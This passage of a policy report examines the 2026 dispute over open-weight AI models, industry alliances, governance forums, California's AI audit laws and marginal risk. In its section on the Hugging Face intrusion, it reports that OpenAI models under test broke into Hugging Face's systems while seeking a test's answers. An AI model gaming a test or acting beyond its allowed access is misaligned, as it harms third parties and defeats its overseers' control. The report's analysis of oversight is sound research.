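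Open weights should also increase competition. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can host a published model and sell access to it, so competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The market for closed models is much more concentrated. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan says that three providers handle about 88% of the requests that US enterprises send to AI services. Kostanyan works for Reflection, which signed the letter and sells open-weight alternatives. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief, Krikorian, estimates that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but earn about 4% of the money.

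The signatories also argue that open weights give customers more control. A customer who holds the weights can keep its data on its own systems, adapt the model, and continue using it if the developer changes its terms. The June shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the letter does not mention, illustrates this argument because nobody could have switched off a downloaded model in the same way.

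The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control once it releases them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But the signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that many independent teams can find and repair faults in a published model. They add that closed models can also be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders never notice. If everyone depends on a few closed models, each one becomes a single point of failure.

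The comparison with open-source software only partly supports this. A programmer can read source code, find the faulty line and publish a correction. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, and retraining a model to remove one fault may leave others in place. Still, outsiders with the weights can examine the model's internal calculations and test it as often as they like, which the developer of a hosted model can prevent. The letter also asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and the proof may come only after a model has been released and can't be recalled. Both camps dispute the evidence on how much risk published weights add.

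Krikorian also answers the complaint that open weights cannot be recalled. He argues that a laboratory's power to cut off access comes from its contract with its customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Moonshot publish powerful weights, mostly beyond the US government's reach, and Hugging Face already hosts two million open models. But some attackers are customers, and a provider can close their accounts. Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, cites Anthropic's disclosure that attackers used its coding tool in a state-linked cyberespionage campaign. Krikorian's argument is stronger when a comparable open model already exists than when a model is the first with a new and dangerous ability.

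The signatories defend distillation in general but distinguish it from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", which they would leave to targeted laws and commercial agreements. The letter does not explain how to tell the two apart. Shivam relays Anthropic's complaint to a Senate committee that operators associated with Alibaba used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in six weeks. Alibaba denied it. Spread evenly, that is about 27 exchanges per account per day, which would look unremarkable from an ordinary business. Using fraudulent accounts presumably counts as unlawful. A developer that pays under its own name and merely breaks the terms of use is harder to classify. Because the letter does not address this case, companies with different interests can sign it more easily. OpenAI signed, as the Hindustan Times observes, after accusing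 DeepSeek of distilling its models in breach of its terms of use.

The letter ends with requests for the government to provide more computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and tests, and avoid premature restrictions on open models, but it contains no requests for the companies that signed it.

### One intrusion as evidence

The best-known example supporting the claim that defenders need open models occurred just before the letter appeared. Attackers entered Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded data. Over a weekend they collected credentials and moved through several internal computer clusters. Hugging Face noticed because it uses language models to pick out real signals among its daily security alerts. Its staff then had to work out what the attackers' recorded actions had done.

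Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains why the closed services were of little use. The investigators had to submit the attacker's real commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they looked the same as an attacker's. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers to reconstruct the timeline, map the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials and the attacker's data stayed inside the company.

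Hugging Face concluded that defenders should have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident, and wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Others went further. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, who saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business is built on open models, told Forlini that they let his team work "without asking anyone's permission".

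The incident shows that safeguards on a hosted model can block a legitimate user during an attack, and that running downloaded weights avoids this problem. But one case cannot show whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall. Hugging Face has unusual expertise and its own computers. A small hospital under the same attack might have had neither, and the weights would then have helped it little.

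Restricted release might also have solved the problem. After the incident, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity work. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might have been able to use a closed model for the analysis, though it would have had to send sensitive data outside the company.

OpenAI (2026) traced the intrusion to its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, both running with reduced refusals for a test. The models were looking for the test's answers. Both models' weights were private, so the case supports the letter's claim that closed models can be dangerous too, but it provides no evidence about what criminals do with downloaded models.

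### Signing a letter and joining an alliance

Nvidia and its partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance three days after the letter and made the Hugging Face case central to their argument. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* credits GLM-5.2 with helping to contain the intrusion, but Hugging Face's first disclosure describes the model only as a tool for analysis.

The alliance's members share security software. Nvidia brought a framework that makes agents' behaviour easier to test and trace. Hugging Face had offered the wider open-source community Safetensors, a file format that stores weights so that opening the file cannot run hidden code. IBM and Red Hat work on digitally signed software patches, and Microsoft has a system in which several agents look for bugs, debate them and try to prove that an attacker could exploit them. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE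 Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* reports that in August Amazon joined with a language for setting limits on what an agent may do, and Mistral published the weights of a model that screens content for safety.

Most of these contributions would be useful to a company that runs only closed models, and none requires a laboratory to publish its best weights. SpaceX has promised more than most members by saying it plans to release the weights of its Grok models.

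Even so, joining the alliance involves more than signing the letter, which only required a company to add its name to an appeal to the government. Shivam describes the alliance as a narrower and more demanding commitment, for companies willing to contribute research, code and models to a common defence. OpenAI and Google signed the letter but stayed out of the alliance. Meta was one of the first to sign, but by late October it was not on Nvidia's list of partners either. Members also lend their names to an announcement centred on the failure of closed services, which would be awkward for OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack, and for Anthropic, which offers its models only as a closed service.

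The difference in cost may be smaller than it seems, since Nvidia's announcement sets no minimum contribution. The announcement also describes no board or voting rights, so it is unclear how much a new member could influence the alliance. The draft guidelines for sharing incident reports give some indication of this. A working group wrote the first proposal, with contributors including Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat, and the Linux Foundation then asked for comments. The Frontier Model Forum used much the same procedure for its jailbreak ratings. In both cases, member companies draft the text and outsiders can comment on it.

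### The complaint about who writes the rules

Suspicion of closed rule-making goes back at least to December 2023, when IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance with founding members including AMD, Intel, Dell, Sony, several universities and some start-ups. O'Brien (2023) reports in *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had accused OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" for rules that would favour their own models and concentrate their power. Chris Padilla of IBM called this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He compared it to Microsoft's old campaigns against open-source rivals to Windows and Office, although Microsoft was hosting the signature page of the open-weights letter less than three years later.

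The complaint holds even if the companies act in good faith. Companies that sell a service know how to monitor users, suspend accounts and update a model overnight, and a committee of such companies will naturally write rules that require these things. A developer of open weights cannot do them once people have downloaded its model, so it could break the rules even if its model is no more dangerous than theirs. The committee might not notice the problem if none of its members had ever released a strong open model.

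The Open Source Initiative also objects on economic grounds. It argues that restrictions would push start-ups from models they can modify to a handful of paid services, with prices set by the incumbents that had asked for the restrictions. It cites an estimate that companies would have to spend nearly $9 trillion to rebuild the open-source software they use. That figure covers open-source software in general, so it is weak evidence of what the economy would lose without open-weight models. The initiative also warns that a ban would stop American researchers and government evaluators from examining Chinese models, which would still exist.

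The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes giving the laboratories the antitrust protection they want for cooperating on security, but only if they commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. This would give start-ups better models and perhaps lower prices. It would not by itself give them a part in the laboratories' discussions, so it addresses the complaint about access better than the one about rule-making.

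The AI Alliance has not become the place where the two camps settle these questions. Its founders launched it before deciding who would run it. In 2024 the alliance was still arguing publicly for open weights, citing models such as Meta's Llama and IBM's Granite. But it is not among the signatories of the August 2026 letter or on Nvidia's October list of partners. IBM, Dell and Intel are on both lists under their own names. This does not prove that the alliance has ended, but by then some of its most prominent founders were campaigning through newer groups.

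### Open weights without open data

The companies' letter represents only part of the open-source camp. On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) endorsed a statement by the Open Forum for AI. Carnegie Mellon University leads this forum, which brings together universities, nonprofits and individual fellows from industry and government. The Open Source Initiative leads the forum's policy work.

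The forum's statement and the companies' letter both favor competition, lower costs, local control and investment in open AI. However, the companies mainly ask the government to leave them free to publish weights, while the forum wants a strategic effort to develop more open models, with new partners from universities, government and non-technical fields. The forum also distinguishes open-source AI from open-weight models, whereas the letter covers only weights.

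Rights groups have other concerns. Giandana Gigena (2026), writing for the digital-rights organisation Access Now in *Openness in AI development*, presents openness as a way to increase people's agency over AI, whereas the letter is mostly about customers' control over their suppliers. Openness can achieve one without the other. For example, a welfare office that uses an open-weight model to assess claims no longer depends on a supplier, but a claimant gains nothing unless somebody can inspect the system on her behalf and challenge its decisions. The Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* presents open weights as a unique resource for activists resisting authoritarian governments, who may need only the weights themselves.

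The sharpest internal criticism, made by David Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker in *Open (For Business)* (2023), is that companies enjoy the reputation of open source without sharing what makes it valuable. They accept that openness can let outsiders examine, reuse and extend a system. But companies often call models open while keeping their data and training methods secret. Even when a model is fully published, a few large firms still control the computing power, data and labour needed to build the next one. Those firms can also profit when volunteers improve tools that fit their products, and can use the good name of open source to argue for lighter regulation.

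Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, which supports the point about secrecy. In *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) extends the point about power to the July letter, arguing that the industry's calls for openness and for safety lead to the same future because neither challenges the companies' control.

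Critics of this kind tend to want public funding as well as open weights. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that open source will not make AI democratic without public infrastructure. In Switzerland, for example, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code, according to Mozilla. Full openness is therefore possible, at least for a developer that does not have to recover its costs by selling the model.

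The companies can reply that the letter uses and defines the term "open weights" and claims nothing more. This is fair to the letter's wording, although Shivam notes that the companies in the campaign often use "open-weight" and "open source" interchangeably, and the letter itself relies heavily on the record of open-source software. Nvidia adds that it releases datasets and training techniques for its model families as well as weights. Most companies publish much less, but a developer can release datasets without giving the full account of its training data that the open-source definition requires.

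Another defence treats openness as a matter of degree. Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* describes work by researchers from universities, companies and civil society who assess data, code, weights and documentation separately and do not prescribe one correct level of openness for every system. On this view, a company that publishes only weights still gives outsiders something useful, provided it says plainly what it has kept back.

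The strength of these replies depends on which benefit the companies claim. A customer needs only the weights to run a model privately, adapt it or leave a supplier, so the letter's arguments about cost and control still hold. The criticism weakens its argument about inspection more. Testers with the weights can learn a great deal about what a model does, but without the training data they may be unable to tell whether it had already seen the test questions or whether somebody planted harmful examples.

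*Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) suggests a way to act before everyone agrees on a definition of open-source AI. The European Union would fund only projects that meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, and reward those that disclose more. A governance forum would need a similar rule before it could reserve a seat for "open source". Nvidia and the Open Source Initiative could both ask for that seat, but only the initiative would likely use it to press for a full account of training data.

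## The case for a shared forum, and for public authority instead

Open-weight developers fear that the rules will suit companies that sell AI as a service, while the laboratories fear that model weights can't be recalled once released. Some people conclude that the two camps should write the rules together, in a body that also includes academics and the groups AI affects. Others conclude that legislatures and regulators should make the rules instead, with forums advising them at most.

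### Why put both camps in one body

An agreement among the frontier laboratories does not bind other developers, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues note in *Who Can Say No?* (2026). An open-weight developer that helped write a safety test would have more reason to run it, and would notice early if the draft required something impossible for open weights.

But a seat on the forum wouldn't oblige a member to follow its rules. Moonshot could attend every meeting, argue against the test, lose the vote and publish its model anyway. A shared forum would get more developers to follow a rule only if they gained more from following it than from breaking it, for example because large customers refused to buy untested models.

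Supporters also argue that companies lack some of the knowledge needed to write good rules. A laboratory can measure how often its model gives wrong medical advice, but hospital staff know which wrong answers a tired doctor would believe. Child-protection groups know how offenders make and trade abuse images. The Partnership on AI has seated such groups alongside companies since 2016. Companies can also consult these groups without giving them a vote, as the Frontier Model Forum does when it invites comments on a draft, but by then the companies have already chosen the problem and drafted a solution.

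The best evidence that a shared forum can work comes from the bodies that both camps have already joined.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

AI agents need to connect to other software, such as calendars, databases and payment systems. Without a common protocol, each pairing of a model with a tool needs its own connector, so ten models and 100 tools would need 1,000 connectors. If they all support the same protocol, each model and tool needs only one implementation, for a total of 110.

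Anthropic published such a protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. A year later it gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Block, which owns Square and Cash App, made a founding gift of goose, an open-source program for running agents on one's own computer, and OpenAI gave AGENTS.md, a format for a text file that tells coding agents how a software project works (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). The foundation has since taken in Agent2Agent, a standard for communication between agents. *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* (Deutscher, 2026) reports further additions in October.

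Anthropic gave ownership of MCP to a foundation, but the engineers who maintained it before the gift still decide what goes into it, after hearing proposals from the wider community. These engineers include staff of both Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI. Model Context Protocol (2025) explains that the foundation's governing board decides on budgets, investments, recruitment of members and new projects, while each project keeps control of its technical direction.

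Seats on the board depend on membership fees. Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists eight Platinum places, each with a guaranteed board seat, at $350,000 each for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI hold all eight. Gold members pay $200,000 each and elect one member to a seat they share. Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* lists Zhong Wu of Shopify in that seat. Silver members pay according to their size and can join working groups. Approved nonprofits, universities and public bodies can join for free but have no vote.

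The eight Platinum companies also fill the technical committee, with one representative each. Anthropic chairs it and Microsoft co-chairs. The committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals before the board approves them. Nalley (2026), who chairs the board and works for Amazon Web Services, adds in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that anyone can watch the committee's meetings. Seven working groups cover subjects such as security and how agents prove their identity. Members of every tier can take part, but the chairs come from the Platinum and Gold tiers.

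The open-source camp is present but has little formal power. Hugging Face joined as a Silver member at launch, and Techzine lists Mistral among the Silver members that followed in February 2026. IBM and Red Hat pay for Gold membership and share Shopify's seat. Agentic AI Foundation (2026) names Mozilla and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology among October's new associates, who have no vote. The Gates Foundation joined in the same quarter as a Gold member, so a charity that can pay $200,000 can help elect a board member.

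These unequal votes would be a serious defect in a body that decided which models people may publish. They do less harm here because nobody has to join the foundation to use MCP, and a developer who dislikes a change can copy the open-source code and develop a separate version. That would be inconvenient, since a common protocol is most useful when everybody uses it, but the possibility limits what the board can do to outsiders.

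Almost everyone involved gained something. Anthropic's design became the common standard, and by the time the company donated MCP, programmers were downloading its development kits more than 97 million times a month. Anthropic's rivals gained some assurance that it would not change the protocol to suit Claude. In January 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released MCP Apps, an extension that lets a tool show a form or a chart inside a conversation, and developers can now build these displays once for both ChatGPT and Claude. People who run open-weight models also benefit, because their software can use the same connectors.

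None of this limits the release of any model, and the members still disagree about open weights. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, said open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Mazin Gilbert, who runs the foundation that Anthropic helped to create, answered such concerns at a conference in Lisbon by saying that open and closed models both have vulnerabilities, and that people can repair the ones they can see. Their disagreement doesn't affect how an agent connects to a database.

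### A benchmark, a media label and a child-safety pledge

MLCommons is a consortium of companies and universities best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a safety benchmark that engineers from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other firms developed with academics and civil society representatives. The benchmark sends a model thousands of prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, hate and self-harm. Automated evaluators count the unsafe answers, and the model receives a grade from Poor to Excellent based on a comparison with small open-weight models.

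The members agreed on a list of hazards and a scoring method, so customers can compare products from both camps. In the first results, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's open-weight Gemma 2 both scored Very Good. The Allen Institute's OLMo, a research model, scored Poor, but the institute could still publish it. The benchmark also doesn't address the hardest question about open weights, because it grades models as developers supply them, not after someone has trained out the safeguards.

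The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes a standard for showing where an image, video or sound recording came from. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded it in 2021, and Google, OpenAI and Meta later joined its steering committee. A camera or AI program that follows the standard attaches a record of how it made the file and signs the record with a cryptographic key. Editing software can add its own signed entries. If somebody alters the file without recording the change, the signature no longer matches.

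C2PA gives news organisations a way to show that a photograph is theirs, and it gives AI companies a common way to label what their products generate. Again, no company has to hold back a model. But anyone can strip the C2PA record from a file, and a person who runs a downloaded open-weight image generator can leave it out, so the standard cannot make dishonest publishers identify themselves.

In April 2024, two nonprofits, All Tech Is Human and Thorn, which works against child sexual abuse, obtained a more demanding agreement from AI companies. Signatories included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as well as Meta, Mistral and Stability AI, which had all published model weights, and Civitai, a website where people share image models. The companies promised to keep abuse material out of training data, to evaluate models for child safety before releasing them, and to stop their services from spreading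 tools made to produce such material.

On paper, this pledge limits release. A developer that found its image model could readily produce abuse material would have to fix the fault before publishing the weights, and a host would have to take down a model built for that purpose. Children stand to gain most, but the companies also reduce their risk of prosecution and disgrace and benefit from Thorn's knowledge of how offenders work. Thorn can publicise a broken promise but cannot fine anyone.

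### What members have to give up

These bodies suggest that rivals cooperate when the result is a public tool or standard and none of them has to give up a product, as with MCP, AILuminate and C2PA.

The child-safety pledge fits less well, because companies from both camps accepted a condition on release. But abuse material is illegal in most countries, and no company could openly sell a model on its ability to produce it, so the signatories gave up very little legitimate business. They would give up far more by promising to withhold a model because it is good at finding software flaws, since defenders pay for that same skill.

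These cases are few, and all of them reached an agreement. A common protocol also becomes more valuable as more companies use it, which might explain the cooperation just as well as the fact that no company had to sacrifice anything. Separating the two explanations would require a shared body whose members had agreed to a limit that cost them sales. The Paris call comes close, since OpenAI and Mistral both promised to shut down systems that go wrong, but signing it does not by itself require either company to give up a product.

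The record therefore supports a shared forum for protocols, measurements and warnings, but it gives little reason to expect the forum's members to agree on which weights a developer may publish.

### Several centres of control

People who want public authority to decide can argue that a legislature, unlike a voluntary forum, can bind companies that refuse to join, can punish those that break the rules, and answers to voters outside the AI industry. Forums can still contribute. For example, after the European Union passed its AI Act, companies, academics and civil society groups helped draft a Code of Practice on how to comply with it.

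*Who Can Say No?* is a more detailed argument for limiting what companies decide about themselves. Three of its four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends, an interest they disclose. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the power of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop or restrain what follows in time. Those people must also answer for failing to act. They argue that at present companies can build and decide, outside evaluators can look and warn, and governments can regulate only within their borders.

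The paper does not propose one new authority to hold all these powers. Its preferred arrangement is polycentric, meaning that several partly independent centres each have their own means of pressure and watch one another:

- Laboratories publish who inside the company can stop a training run or a release, and who can overrule that person.
- Governments write the same questions into contracts when they buy AI, and legislatures attach them to military budgets.
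- Pension funds and other investors ask the questions of every company they own, and vote accordingly.
- Hospitals, banks and other users refuse to buy from a laboratory that cannot answer, and name a person who can overrule the system in their own work.

If one centre fails, another may still act. Pressure from customers and investors can also cross borders that laws cannot. But the arrangement depends on people asking the questions and acting on the answers. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that if buyers and investors don't, the first laboratory to accept scrutiny bears the burden and gets nothing in return.

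They would start with steps a company can take alone. It would record every important decision, the name of the person who made it, and any objections. It would also publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team needed to check it. If building keeps getting faster and checking does not, unexamined problems will pile up from one model to the next. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July.

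The next stage is a contract that places a supervisor inside the laboratory. Amodei has promised to admit outside evaluators with the same level of access as employees and has compared them to bank supervisors. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank supervisor also has pay that the bank cannot cut off in a dispute, a known series of steps from a question to an order, and the power to stop something at the end of those steps. They want a pooled fund to pay the laboratory's supervisor, who could halt a very large training run, the release of a highly capable model, or the use of autonomous agents outside a test environment.

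The last stage is legislation, because a contract binds only those who sign it and is weakest when the stakes are high. A laboratory ordered to halt years of work could withdraw, restructure itself or move the work abroad. Banking supervision followed the same order. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members and could suspend or expel them. Public regulators later took over this task under statute. Legislation is not enough by itself either. The Swiss supervisor had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but it did not use its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

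The paper collects 50 older ways of saying no, from the football referee to the Roman tribune's veto, and finds that almost all began as a single rule. The list is the paper's own selection and favours rules that lasted long enough to become famous, so it is better evidence that such mechanisms can grow from small beginnings than that this one will.

Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that the design has a gap when it comes to open weights. An open-weight developer can record its decisions and publish its building and checking times for each release. But once the weights are public, "there is no company for a supervisor to sit inside", and the paper leaves it to open-model developers to say what independent challenge would look like for them.

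An open model is easier to supervise before it is published. A supervisor could work in Mistral's offices while the company trained a model and could object to its release, but could do nothing about the copies afterwards. A hospital that runs a downloaded model could still name someone to overrule it, and a government could still set conditions for its own agencies. Neither measure would constrain a criminal who runs the model at home, though the police could act if they found him.

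### Private certifiers with a public licence

Dean Ball would give government a smaller role. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that government should license and oversee private bodies that certify AI developers. Ball was then a fellow of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, and held posts at two think tanks, the Mercatus Center and the Foundation for American Innovation. Later in 2025 he worked on AI policy at the White House for some months.

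Developers could choose whether to take part. A licensed body would certify those that met a higher standard of care than the law otherwise demands. In return, they would be protected from tort liability, the duty to compensate people for harm, when a customer's misuse caused the harm. Suppose somebody used a model to break into a hospital's network and the hospital sued the developer for carelessness. If the developer were certified, the law would shield it from that claim; otherwise, it would have to defend itself in court.

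Ball prefers this to a single regulator because he doubts that a central agency could adapt fast enough. He notes that several earlier rules defined a frontier model by a fixed threshold, and many missed the reasoning models that appeared soon afterwards. As ordinary models improve, a fixed threshold also starts to cover small firms that cannot afford to comply. He would instead regulate the company and its practices, and let several competing licensed bodies try different methods. These bodies could also pass safety information between laboratories, because he thought antitrust law made it risky for the companies to share it directly. Justice Department officials took a more relaxed view of such exchanges in 2026.

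If certifiers compete, a developer may choose the most lenient one. Ball says his proposal includes safeguards against this race to the bottom. Rosenbacke and colleagues worry more about who pays the certifiers. They cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that took millions from the energy company Enron and approved its accounts before both collapsed. They argue that a developer should never be able to dismiss the people who check it.

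In 2025, Ball judged that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risks, but he thought this might change and left the decision to the governance system he was proposing. Open-weight companies would have strong reasons to seek certification under that system, because protection from lawsuits over misuse is especially valuable to a developer that cannot see or stop misuse. Certifiers would have to choose between requiring monitoring, which would exclude all of these companies, and protecting them from claims over harms they could no longer prevent.

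### California's SB 813

California has gone furthest towards putting something like this into law. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), which analyses the January 2026 version of the bill, lists Fathom as its source. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* summarises an earlier version, close to Ball's bargain, in which private bodies would certify AI systems and certification might protect developers in civil lawsuits. The Assembly passed the final bill by 67 votes to six, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and it became Chapter 179 of the state's 2026 statutes on 9 September.

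The enacted law sets up independent verification organisations, private bodies that can assess AI systems once the state has recognised their expertise and independence. California's Government Operations Agency runs the scheme. A companion law, AB 1405, covers auditors in general. From 2029, auditors must register before selling audits of whether an AI company's internal controls meet state law. They may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, as an employee of the audited company, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months.

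The result resembles Ball's plan in that private experts do the checking, government decides who is qualified, and developers choose whether to take part. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says that no company needs an audit to do business in the state, but that having one can help reduce its liability for harm. Ball's plan would give companies a clearer reason to volunteer because it promises a defined protection, while California leaves more of the question of liability to the courts.

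These organisations are still evaluators, not supervisors, by the standard of Rosenbacke and colleagues. A developer that need not hire one can release its model without asking. Governor Gavin Newsom may want to go further. On 18 September he ordered the state to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. His order also includes the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier companies and developing a "kill switch" that government can verify. A kill switch, like the shutdown promise in the Paris call, could not stop people from running weights they had already downloaded.

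Independence will also cost money. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. This shows how much an outside investigator may depend on the company it is investigating, even without taking a fee, though it does not show that METR's findings were wrong.

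Positions on the law do not follow the split over open weights. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills and called on Congress to set mandatory national requirements based on capability. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News, in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, that industry could not be left to assess itself.

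Public authority does not end the dispute over who gets a seat. According to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, SB 813 provides for working groups in which interested parties help identify safety standards. An open-weight developer will want standards that it can meet at release, while a laboratory that sells a service can also offer years of monitoring as evidence of safety. The agency will have to decide how much that monitoring should count and whom to invite when it makes that decision.

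## Does publishing model weights add risk that cannot be undone?

Everyone in this dispute accepts that a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. They disagree about how much danger those weights add to a world that already has closed models, search engines and skilled criminals. A standards group has to assess that added danger before it can decide whether open releases should meet conditions that hosted services don't have to meet.

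### Marginal risk

Researchers call the added danger marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, defined it for open models as the increase in risk from deliberate misuse, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. It is a subtraction:

*marginal risk = risk with the release − risk with the best tools already available*

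If there is a 2% chance each year that criminals black out a regional power grid with today's tools, and a new open model would raise that chance to 2.1%, the model's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points. The marginal risk can be this small even if the model gives detailed help to anyone who asks, because criminals could already get most of that help elsewhere.

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing this, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness, also sets out. Take a developer that is about to publish a model with a talent for finding flaws in software. It would have to:

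1. Specify the threat. It might choose a small gang that wants to break into hospital booking systems and demand a ransom.
2. Work out the existing risk without open models. Such gangs already use bought tools, stolen passwords and closed models that they trick into helping.
3. Examine the existing defences, such as backups, software updates and staff who watch for intruders.
4. Produce evidence of the marginal risk. It could give some teams the new model and others the best existing tools, then count how many test networks each group enters.
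5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. Hospitals could search for flaws with the same model, provided they have people to repair them.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. A test network may be easier to enter than a real hospital, and the gang may adapt the model after release.

Many arguments about open models arise because people skip steps in assessing risk. For example, getting a model to explain something dangerous shows little about marginal risk, the risk the model adds, if a library book contains the same explanation. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that past studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk in most of them. This lack of evidence does not show that open models are safe. The paper's 25 authors came mostly from universities and nonprofits,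 but also from Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla's AI company, which favour open release.

In 2024 they considered the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, a field with long experience of earlier tools. They also expected the risks to change as models and defences improved. Their judgement that the risk was low needs to be reassessed now that laboratories restrict access to their best cyber models.

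The subtraction can also mislead when many developers use it. If ten developers each publish a model that adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of a blackout, each can truthfully say that its own release changed little, yet together they have raised the risk from 2% to 3%. The order of release also matters, because the first developer to publish a dangerous capability adds nearly all the risk, and a rival that publishes an equal model a week later adds almost none. Each may therefore decide to publish because it expects the other to. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* warned in December 2025 that careless releases by one developer encourage this reasoning in others.

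### What a developer can and cannot take back

Transformer gives the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 as an example of a release that its publishers couldn't undo. Once it was public, people discovered it could produce child sexual abuse material. Its publishers eventually withdrew it, but it still circulates widely.

Withholding a harmless model is easier to correct than publishing a dangerous one, because a company can always publish later but can't undo publication. Waiting makes most sense when tests under way could still change the company's decision. If nobody is learning anything in the meantime, a delay just keeps the model from people who would have used it well.

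Users can remove the safeguards from models with published weights, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that closed models have a similar weakness if customers can fine-tune them. But the developer of a closed model can withdraw the fine-tuning service when it discovers the problem.

In practice, some control over a model remains after its weights are published. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device. Many users of very large models will rent them from hosting companies, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with these companies to monitor use. This wouldn't stop a criminal group with its own servers, but it might catch a less capable group.

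The danger from a published model can also change. A model that finds flaws in the software of 2026 is less dangerous once people have fixed those flaws. But users may give a published model better tools or train it further, so tests at release can underestimate what it will eventually do.

### What a lag of several months is worth

The best closed models are more capable than the best open ones, which limits how much an open release can add to what people can already do with AI. But the developer of a closed model can monitor how customers use it, so an open model can add risk even when it is weaker than the best closed one.

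Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models since January by four months on average, or eight points on the index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about seven points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. Mozilla's September estimate was about the same, although Mozilla described the gap as shrinking.

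The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test in which models interpret photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. For cyber capabilities, Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate of four to seven months from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

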